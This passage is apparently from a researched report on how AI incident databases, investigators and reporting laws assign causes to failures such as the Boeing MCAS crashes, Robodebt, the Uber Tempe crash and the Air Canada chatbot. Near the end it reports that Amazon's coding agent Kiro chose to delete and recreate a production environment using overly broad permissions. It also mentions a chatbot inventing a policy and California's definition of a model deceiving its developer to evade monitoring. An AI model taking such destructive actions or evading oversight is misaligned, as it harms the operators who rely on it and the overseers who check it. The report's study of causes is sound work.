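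The machine-made label in the same entry nonetheless gives "AI" as the main cause. A CSET coder more carefully noted that it was unclear whether MCAS relied on machine learning or on "sophisticated rules". AIM, the OECD's monitor, has at least two entries for the crashes. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) describes MCAS as "an AI-driven component" because it makes automated decisions based on sensor data, which a thermostat also does. In the OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), one machine-written explanation uses the word "infer" for what MCAS does with its sensor inputs. That is the key verb in the OECD's definition of AI, but the explanation gives no evidence that it applies to MCAS.

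The mistaken AI label on Incident 3 in the AI Incident Database came from the people and programs that sorted the reports, and mostly not from journalists. Only one of the incident's 19 report titles mentions AI, and it is the title of an essay on the blogging site Medium. One news report in the database repeats a description of MCAS as "several lines of coding".

People also contributed to the crashes, but the first account of who was responsible was misleading. According to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024), Boeing initially focused on the airline's maintenance after the Lion Air crash and suggested that the pilots were at fault. Indonesian investigators concluded in 2019 that a repair shop had indeed calibrated the replacement sensor wrongly, but they also criticised a design that relied on a single sensor and manuals that didn't tell pilots about MCAS. The US House Transportation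 Committee's *Final Committee Report* has sections on "a plan to downplay MCAS" and on fragmented oversight of it.

American investigators, commenting on the Ethiopian report, thought it should have said more about how the crew handled the emergency. Experts with the full flight data still disagree about how to divide the human part of the cause, but they agree that MCAS was a fixed control law. The case is coded "rules" and "people".

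Arkansas's Medicaid programme, public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for carers to visit disabled people at home. Nurses used their own judgement to set each person's hours of care until 2016, when the programme switched to a written procedure. A nurse asked more than 200 questions, software used some of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, and the group determined the hours.

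*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) lists the case under "AI failures" and reports that many people lost care although their health had not changed. The agency and its software vendor received complaints but found nothing wrong. They discovered that the software mishandled conditions including diabetes and cerebral palsy only after a lawsuit forced them to inspect it. The errors gave wrong results for more than 19 percent of the people in the programme.

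That percentage distinguishes two harms that the phrase "algorithm cut care" combines. Some people lost hours because the software applied the formula incorrectly. Fixing the software would have helped them, but not the people who lost hours because the formula, applied correctly, allowed them fewer than their nurse had.

Both harms get the code "rules" because the finished formula was fixed and did not learn from new cases. A strict coder might hesitate, because researchers had used data on the care people received to design the groups. The code "people" also fits, since officials chose the formula and left the affected patients with no effective way to challenge it except by going to court.

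The case also shows that technical errors can come to light by chance. A state judge struck the method down in 2018 because the agency had not given the public proper notice of it. The mistakes over cerebral palsy came out when the patients' lawyers questioned the people responsible for the system. If the state had followed the notice rules or settled early, the public might never have heard about the mistakes.

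Robodebt received the most thorough inquiry of the three, a royal commission with the power to compel documents and testimony. The program averaged a person's annual income over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half, the program assumed an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, recalculated the benefits and produced a debt.

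The agency had used averaging before Robodebt, but staff had usually looked into a mismatch first and could ask employers for payslips. From 2015, the agency made the people who received its letters disprove the averaged figure themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not reply, the agency used the average.

The commission found in its July 2023 report that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging would need a change in the law. Officials went ahead without one, and the proposal that ministers approved did not mention the problem. Review tribunals later overturned individual debts, but the government kept using the method until November 2019. By then it had raised roughly A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

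The codes are again "rules" and "people", and "people" matters more here. Better programming could not have fixed the scheme, because the annual tax data did not show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. Most of the commission's findings concern what officials knew and when.

### Learned detectors and the people around them

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as "Uber AV Killed Pedestrian in Arizona", with 25 reports. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct what the software did from the car's logs.

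| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified the object as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified the object as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The classification changed back to "other" |
| 1.2 | The software again classified the object as a bicycle, now in the car's path, and a programmed one-second delay on braking began |
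| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car began to slow down and sounded an alarm |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took hold of the steering wheel |

The unstable classification came from a learned model, since perception software of this kind learns its categories from labelled examples. But the changes in category did so much damage because of ordinary program logic. Each time the category changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

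Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms were making the car brake hard. They had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The car might have braked in time with either a steadier classifier or a program that kept the object's tracking history.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, and attributed both to a weak safety culture. This statement doesn't mention the software, which the rest of the report covers in detail, so a database editor who copied only the statement would record a human error and omit the learned model. The AIID's title has the opposite problem because it mentions only the car. News coverage supports the codes "learned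 model" and "people", and the NTSB's reconstruction adds "rules".

On 20 October 2025, a false alarm from a machine-learning detector led police officers to draw their guns on Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, and handcuff him outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of Doritos with friends after football practice. Omnilert's software, which searches camera footage for objects that look like firearms, had flagged him.

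According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety managers and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it, which should have ended the matter. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

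Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why police came to a school after an alert had been cancelled. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that text only after police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district told investigators that it had trained its principals in person, but it had no attendance records.

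The investigation also found that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. Harmless alerts were therefore normal for the system, and the district relied on its reviewers to stop them. On 20 October the reviewers stopped the false alert within two minutes, but a colleague who had not seen their decision escalated it.

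The AI Incident Database's summary of *Incident 1250* describes the false alert and the search but not the cancellation. The entry includes three news reports from the first days after the incident. One, from the *Guardian*, opens by reporting that the AI system itself "called local police". The machine-generated label lists AI as the main cause.

The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) draws on dozens of articles, one of them headlined "Official: Human error, not AI gun detection system, led to incident". The monitor's software mentioned the human error reported in that article but still wrote that the AI's malfunction "played a pivotal role". That is defensible under the but-for test, since nobody would have called the police without the alert. But "malfunction" is a doubtful word for an output that the district expected and had hired people to check. The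 official's claim in the headline is no better, because the detector did flag an unarmed boy. The causes are coded as "learned model" and "people".

The inquiry did not settle why the detector flagged Allen. An Omnilert spokesperson said that lighting on the bag and other problems in the image had made it look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the bag, triggered the alert. Either explanation can seem plausible from the footage, but the footage can't show which features a learned detector responded to.

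The finding on race is also weaker than it sounds. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that investigators found no evidence of bias. According to the Banner, the reason is that the software considers moving objects, not a person's race. But a detector can make more mistakes with darker-skinned people even if race isn't an input. Ruling that out would require comparing false alerts across many students.

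Accounts differ on how many people checked the alert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a first review by Omnilert's monitoring staff before an alert reaches the school, while the district's account begins with the district's reviewers. If Matthews is right, someone at the company may have looked at the image and passed it on, which would make the company's staff partly responsible for an error that the databases attribute to its software.

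A lawsuit may reveal more, because a court can order Omnilert to produce its logs. Allen and three other teenagers sued the company, the county, its school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges officials used the technology with no protocols to guard against false alerts.

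### A chatbot whose workings nobody examined

On the day in November 2022 that Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the claim and offered a coupon for C$200.

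In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told customers. Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission".

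The case soon became a standard example of hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a generative model produces with apparent confidence. eDiscovery Today covered it under the title *Airline's Chatbot Hallucinates Bereavement Policy, Now Must Pay* (2024). Business Law Today treats the decision as a reminder that companies are liable for "their AI tools". The OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) calls the chatbot "AI-powered" and attributes the loss to the AI system's malfunction.

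In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639*, the machine-made label again gives AI as the main cause. The entry also lists the chatbot, alongside Air Canada, among the parties that "developed and deployed an AI system", which is close to the argument Rivers rejected, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The tribunal did not establish what kind of software the chatbot was. Rivers wrote that Air Canada "did not provide any information about the nature of its chatbot", and the decision describes chatbots only in general terms, as automated systems that respond to a person's prompts. The tribunal did not need to settle the question, because Rivers reasoned that an airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The claim was also small, at C$880, and the tribunal decided it from written submissions without an oral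 hearing, so nobody had to explain the software under questioning.

The limited evidence suggests that the chatbot's error was not a hallucination. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, quotes an Air Canada spokesperson as saying that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available. This is consistent with the timing of Moffatt's conversation, which took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot's reply reads like policy text with a link, and the airline later told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to prepared answers, one of which was wrong or out of date.

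But the correction can also go too far. *Proving AI's misrepresentations* concludes flatly that the chatbot was not AI-driven, while the spokesperson ruled out only generative AI. According to an Ars Technica report reproduced on downes.ca, Air Canada's chief information officer had described the chatbot as an AI "experiment". Many customer-service chatbots of that period used a learned model to choose which prepared answer fitted a question. If Air Canada's did, the model may have picked the wrong answer, or it may have picked the right one from a script that nobody had updated.

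An old or careless script is the more likely explanation, but nobody outside the airline can confirm it. The codes are "cannot tell" and "people". The second applies because Rivers found that the airline had been careless.

### Three wrong labels out of six, and why that is not a rate

| Case | How the databases or their users filed it | Codes after the inquiry | What the inquiry had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
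| Boeing 737 MAX | Main cause "AI"; "AI-driven component" | Rules; people | Why the aircraft crashed |
| Arkansas home care | "AI failures" | Rules; people | Whether the state could lawfully use the method |
| Robodebt | Main cause "AI" | Rules; people | How the scheme began and why it continued |
| Uber, Tempe | Title names the self-driving car | Learned model; rules; people | The probable cause, and how to prevent another crash |
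| Baltimore County | Main cause "AI"; "malfunction" | Learned model; people | Whether complaints about the system were justified |
| Air Canada | Main cause "AI"; "AI-powered" | Cannot tell; people | Whether the airline owed a refund |

The MIT-derived software gave the Boeing, Baltimore and Air Canada entries the same three labels as Robodebt. If the AI label is taken to refer to learned models, it is wrong in three of the six cases and unproven in a fourth. A learned model did contribute in the other two, but the label leaves out people whose actions were necessary for the harm.

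Some public statements erred in the other direction. Boeing blamed pilots, and a Baltimore County official attributed the incident there to human error instead of the detector. Boeing had an interest in its version, and the official was defending a system the district had bought. An editor who relied on either statement would have replaced one incomplete cause with another.

"People" appears in all six rows, partly because courts and commissions exist largely to find out who had a duty and whether they met it. They can question witnesses and read documents, and when a system uses hand-written rules they can also find the faulty line, as happened in Arkansas. They can't question a learned model like a witness or find a faulty line in it. The NTSB logged each change of category in the Uber car but did not explain why the model kept changing, and the explanations of the Baltimore alert conflict.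 Because their methods are better suited to exposing other causes, inquiries are likely to assign too little of the cause to learned models.

The AI label was wrong in three of these six cases, but they are too few and too unusual to show what share of all AI labels are wrong. Even in a random sample, three wrong labels out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence interval. These cases were not a random sample. Richards and colleagues note that official investigation reports are absent for most incidents in the AIID, and that the Uber crash had them because it was a transport accident. The other cases reached an inquiry because people died, because a government programme harmed thousands, because police pointed guns at schoolchildren, or because one grieving customer was unusually persistent.

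Studying only incidents that led to an inquiry can badly distort the estimated share due to each cause. For example, hand-written rules might have caused 100 of 1,000 incidents, and learned models the other 900. Inquiries might reach one in ten of the rule-based incidents, because many involve public programmes that lawyers can challenge, but only one in a hundred of the others. They would then cover ten rule-based incidents and nine involving learned models. A study of only those 19 would put the rule-based share at 53 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent.

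Five of the six cases also began before ChatGPT existed, and none is known to have involved a large language model. Their findings are therefore of little help in understanding incidents such as Cursor's invented login policy or the deletion of PocketOS's database. No official inquiry has published a cause for either incident.

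## Mandatory reports and company logs

Few incidents are officially investigated. More often, only the company's staff have access to the logs, though in some industries the law requires the company to report what happened. These reports are good evidence for facts that a machine records, such as whether a car was driving itself and how fast it was going. They are much weaker evidence for why the car behaved as it did, because the forms seldom require an explanation and giving one could expose the company to liability.

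### Why a parked robotaxi can have an automation crash

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving two kinds of automation. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a person watches the road.

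For a vehicle with an ADS, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a report when three conditions hold:

1. The vehicle was involved in a crash on a public road. It need not have touched anything, if someone alleges that its driving contributed.
2. The system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it.
3. The crash had serious results, such as a death, a trip to hospital, a struck pedestrian, a fired airbag or a towed vehicle, or the damage probably exceeded $1,000. Below $1,000, the company must still report if its vehicle was the only one involved or hit something.

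None of these conditions concerns fault. In September 2026, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when a car moved into the turning lane behind it and hit its rear. The ADS was on, so Waymo reported the crash under the property-damage rule. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a register of incidents involving commercial robots, reproduces Waymo's account and lists the crash as a separate case. A human driver waiting at that light would probably have had the same crash, so the incident would fail the AI Incident Database's but-for test.

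The wide trigger makes sense because NHTSA uses the reports to choose crashes for follow-up, and a company that had to report only the crashes it caused would be judging its own fault. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to file even if it has not verified a claim or disagrees with it. The reports are leads for investigators, and counting them as failures of automation distorts the evidence.

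### How often the automated car was to blame

The best recent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the narratives of 977 separate incidents that companies reported between July 2021 and December 2024. All involved vehicles designed to drive without a human within a limited area. For each crash, the researchers judged whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor, and two of them had to agree.

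| What the researchers concluded | Incidents | Share of 977 |
|---|---|---|
| Not on a public road, not a crash, or automation off | 239 | 24.5% |
| A crash, but the automated vehicle was not the primary contributor | 657 | 67.2% |
| The automated vehicle may have been the primary contributor | 25 | 2.6% |
| The automated vehicle was the primary contributor | 52 | 5.3% |
| Missing narrative, or contribution unknown | 4 | 0.4% |

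Automation caused only 52 of the 977 crashes, or 77 at most. In 107 cases, a person had been driving manually for longer than a last-second swerve. The automated vehicle was the primary contributor in a larger share of the worse crashes. Among the 159 that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, it was the primary contributor in 14 and possibly in another nine.

These figures concern the whole vehicle. As the Tempe crash showed, investigators need the car's logs to tell a learned model's mistake from a badly written rule. The 52 is therefore an upper limit on clear model failures in this set, assuming the researchers judged the crashes correctly.

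More recent crashes look similar. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, including 24 in which the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. In 24 other crashes, someone ran into the Waymo from a different direction. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

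Who hit whom is only a rough guide to cause, though. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it, but a fifth hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The Waymo touched nothing, but it should not have stopped there. "Routing error" could mean a bad map, a faulty rule or a wrong prediction, so the Waymo's part should be coded "cannot tell".

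Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. A coder who assumed that a stationary car is blameless would clear the system in both cases without evidence.

A check that doesn't rely on judging fault supports the hand-coded figures. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used the form's contact-area fields to work out which vehicle struck the other. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them, with a wide statistical uncertainty of roughly one in four to one in 20. For human drivers, the ratio in a national sample was one to one. Driverless cars could still contribute to some of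 these collisions by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of that in how the cars were moving at impact.

### When the operator tells the story

The operator's employees write the narratives that Teoh and colleagues coded. Jang tested how much this matters by giving the narratives to a language model and telling it to work out who struck whom from the physical contact alone, ignoring fault. The contact fields showed the automated vehicle as the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only seven. Jang attributes this to the operator's framing in the narratives, which influences the model's answers. Some of the 19 disagreements may have another cause, since damage to the front of a car doesn't prove that it was the one moving.

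Narratives also leave things out. Of 112 reports in which a field recorded a fired airbag, at least 20 had narratives that didn't mention one. Of 512 reports in which a field named a police agency, at least 237 had narratives that didn't mention the police. Some of these omissions are surely habit and boilerplate, but they mean that people who read the narratives, including Teoh and colleagues, may have worked from incomplete accounts. The public files don't show how many of the 657 crashes would move to another row if the companies released their logs.

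NHTSA also lets companies claim confidentiality for three of the most useful fields for establishing cause: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its makers designed it for, and the narrative. Tesla redacted every narrative for its robotaxis until May 2026, when it released all 17. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, most of those crashes were not the automated system's fault, so the secrecy may have made Tesla's software look worse than it was.

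In two of the released narratives, a person was driving the car by remote control when it crashed. In July 2025, a safety monitor in Austin asked for help because the car would not move forward. A remote operator took over and drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a remote operator drove another car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, a safety monitor was behind the wheel both times.

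A third such crash followed in Houston. Electrek (2026) notes that the Houston report was the first of Tesla's 22 to list the operator type as remote, so anyone sorting the file by that field would have missed the other two. All three crashes are in the federal file of automated-driving crashes, presumably because the automation had been on within the previous 30 seconds. They get the code "people" because the immediate cause was a person's driving, although the remote operator in the July crash took over because the car had failed to move.

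Another reason the operator field is unreliable is that companies fill it in differently. For driverless trips, Waymo enters "none", while its former rival Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that treating "none" as driverless gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. The "remote" entry doesn't reliably identify human drivers either, because it covers both people who steer the car from a distance and people who only advise it. NHTSA acknowledges that companies also made a more basic error in the older data, sometimes reporting Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2.

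Some operators do report facts that embarrass them. May Mobility told NHTSA that a car in Atlanta hit a fire hydrant after its safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which stopped the car from steering itself. This is a "people" case with unusually clear evidence. The account also suits the company, because its software appears largely blameless.

A requirement to report crashes misses failures that don't cause one. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes Waymos that drove past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place. These incidents were more clearly the automated system's own mistakes than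 most of the crashes in the file, but the order did not require Waymo to report any of them as a crash.

### Medical devices and missing detail

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on medical devices for decades. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could do serious harm if they happened again. A manufacturer can file a report without admitting that the device was the cause.

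The standard study of learned models in these reports is now mainly of historical interest. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined 266 safety events from 2015 to October 2021 that involved devices using machine learning. They attributed 93 percent to the device and 7 percent to the way people used it. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, were the most common contributor and played a part in 82 percent of events, so errors by the algorithm itself can explain only a small part of the total. Use errors were about four times as likely as device problems to harm someone.

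If a database recorded all 266 as "AI failures", the label would fit the product involved, but most of the failures did not come from the algorithm. The number attributed to the algorithm also depends on where one draws the boundary of the AI system. If a scanner produces a blurred image and the model then misreads it, a hospital engineer may blame the scanner, while a machine-learning researcher may call it poor generalisation.

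Later work shows how often a report can't be classified. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices with machine learning. They judged 108, or 25 percent, to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148, or 34 percent, contained too little information to decide. The remaining 173 concerned something else. The share of AI-related reports could be anywhere from zero, if none of the potentially related or undecided reports involved the AI, to 60 percent, if all of them did. Babic and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports on AI devices, so one company's filing habits can affect the overall results.

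In February 2026, Reuters reported on AI-assisted medical tools, including TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury before TruDi's maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replied that no credible evidence connected the system or its AI to the alleged injuries, and that the reports showed only that surgeons had been using TruDi when something went wrong.

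Integra is right about what such reports can show, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. The jump from eight to 100 is a good reason to investigate, but by itself it could reflect a worse product, more operations, more attentive hospitals or lawsuits that encouraged people to report. A useful test would be to compare injury rates per operation with and without the AI feature, then check the recorded instrument positions in the operations that went wrong.

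### What a cloud provider's logs leave out

Engineers inside a company can see far more than a regulator or a journalist. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025 in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The researchers had internal incident records, post-incident reviews and service logs, and they assigned each incident one of four causes.

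| Cause | Incidents | Share | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model | 94 | 60% | Time-outs, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Badly configured deployment templates, faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong request headers, invalid output |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Rollout problems, badly set alerts |

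The four causes describe which part of the service needs attention. The 4 percent for operations is not the share of human error, because people also misconfigured the deployment templates and the request headers, which are counted under infrastructure and model configuration. A reader can't convert the four causes into "rules" or "people" without the underlying records, which Microsoft keeps confidential.

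The study reports an agreement score of 0.89, which sounds like a high level of accuracy. Five engineers first labelled about 31 incidents each. The team then drew 31 incidents from the whole set, labelled them again independently and compared the two sets of labels. The score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

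Two people assigning labels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree about 43 percent of the time. If the two labellers agreed on 29 of 31 incidents, or 93.5 percent, kappa would be (0.935 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), which is about 0.89. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.

Kappa measures how consistently people apply the rulebook. Like agreement between database coders, it does not measure whether they found the true cause. For example, when an incident had several causes, the study's engineers chose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. Two people following that rule will agree almost every time, even if the summary's author mentioned a minor cause first.

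A successful repair would be better evidence that the engineers had found the cause, but in 75 of the 156 incidents they took no action or only monitored the service, often because the problem cleared up by itself. The labels on those incidents may well be right, but there was no repair to confirm it.

None of the four categories covers what a model says or does. "Invalid output" comes closest, but Ranganathan and colleagues use it for encoding errors and similar faults, and it accounts for only about five incidents. If a support chatbot invents a login policy in good English, the service has answered the request on time and without an error code, so the answer would not count as a failure in this study.

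That scope is reasonable for engineers whose job is to keep a service running. But the study doesn't show that 60 percent of all AI incidents come from the inference engine, because it covers outages and leaves out harmful answers. Most press-based databases have the opposite bias, since they collect strange outputs and mostly exclude routine outages.

### What European and Californian law asks about cause

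Regulators could ask better questions under laws written specifically for AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California followed that September with SB 53, a law on the most powerful models.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is usually due within 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or sooner for deaths and widespread disruption. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation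 of the causes.

The ban on altering evidence is valuable, but the causal condition creates a risk that the American crash order avoids. Under that order, a robotaxi company must report first and can argue about cause later, whereas a European provider has to form a view on cause to know whether it must report. If the provider sincerely concludes that a hospital misused its software, it may decide that it has nothing to file, and officials might never see a disputed case. "Reasonable likelihood" is a low threshold, which should reduce this risk if authorities enforce it.

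The Act places a separate reporting duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under a voluntary code of practice, they should report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Of the schemes here, this comes closest to collecting what an investigator would need to recognise a learned model's failure.

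SB 53 requires much less. A developer has 15 days to give California's Office of Emergency Services the date of a "critical safety incident", the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. There is no separate field for cause, but the definition distinguishes some causes, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also includes a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

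Few incidents will meet those thresholds. Neither Cursor's invented policy nor PocketOS's deleted database injured anyone, so based on the public facts, SB 53 would not have required a report of either.

Outsiders will see little of what companies do file. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law, and the state office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The EU Act binds authorities to confidentiality and creates no public register of incidents. The American crash files have gaps, but they are still unusually open.

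### Fields that would separate the causes

A short set of extra fields would go a long way towards separating "rules", "people", "learned model" and "cannot tell".

| Field | What it would help to separate | Nearest existing version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the part that produced the harmful output was learned, hand-written or mixed | Rules from learned model | The American crash form has a software version, which companies can redact |
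| Who or what was in control, second by second | People from software | The crash form's operator type, which companies fill in differently |
| The exact input and output, and whether engineers could reproduce the fault | A faulty rule from an unexpected model response | The EU code for general-purpose models |
| Permissions and human checks between the output and the harm | People from learned model, or a case of both | The EU code's question about safeguards |
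| Whether the cause is known, suspected or unknown, and on what evidence | Cannot tell from everything else | The "known" and "potential" labels in the GMF taxonomy |

The last field matters most in the first few days, when a company may not know the cause. Without it, an employee facing a deadline has to choose a cause or leave readers of the narrative to decide. NHTSA sought approval in 2026 to collect crash reports for three more years, with modifications, so it has a chance to add such fields.

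Even with better forms, reporters would still have a stake in where the blame falls. A company that trained a model may prefer to blame the customer's settings, and a customer may prefer to blame the model. The same problem affects company statements after disputed incidents with coding agents. Under American law, carmakers face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each untruthful or late report. The fines should discourage lies, but they do less to prevent a report that is accurate but omits embarrassing facts.

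Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system can help people learn from incidents or hold companies to account, but rarely does both well, because people are less candid when they might be fined. They suggest running separate systems, as aviation does with its voluntary programmes for pilots, controllers, technicians and others. For AI, however, a confidential system might collect the most honest accounts of what caused incidents while the public databases continued to rely on press statements.

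Several independent reporters can partly offset one reporter's bias. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air-traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added information to another 7 percent. After a collision between two cars, evidence can likewise come from both drivers, the damaged vehicles and perhaps a police officer. When an AI agent makes a mistake, the only evidence may be the logs of the company that sold the agent and the customer who gave it access.

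Companies also differ in their access to logs, which affects how many crashes they report as well as the causes they identify. NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. A maker of older driver-assistance systems may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A company that invests in good logging can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't, so a regulator would have to require a minimum standard of logging before using the reports to compare them.

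## Recent incidents whose cause is disputed

Few of the recent failures of coding agents and chatbots have led to a public filing, so outsiders have to work out what went wrong from company statements and what employees tell journalists. These accounts often conflict, with one side blaming the AI system and the other blaming the people who set it up or relied on it. In several of the best-known cases, both sides seem to have most of their facts right.

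### Amazon's outage and an agent with too much access

In mid-December 2025, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours in one region. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, 2026).

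Amazon replied on 20 February 2026, the day after the story appeared. According to TechTarget, the newspaper had counted at least two outages involving AI tools, while Amazon acknowledged only one, which affected one service in one of its 39 regions. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes a spokesperson as saying the event "was the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

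*Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of the press coverage, reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before its changes take effect. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

Both sides agree that somebody gave Kiro too much access, but they disagree about whether Kiro's decision to delete the environment counts as a cause. The access error made the deletion possible but doesn't explain why Kiro attempted it.

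The argument for Amazon's position has some merit, but it shows only that other causes were possible. An engineer or an ordinary script with the same access could have done the same damage, and companies restrict access because anyone can make a mistake.

### When a human mistake and a model's choice are both necessary

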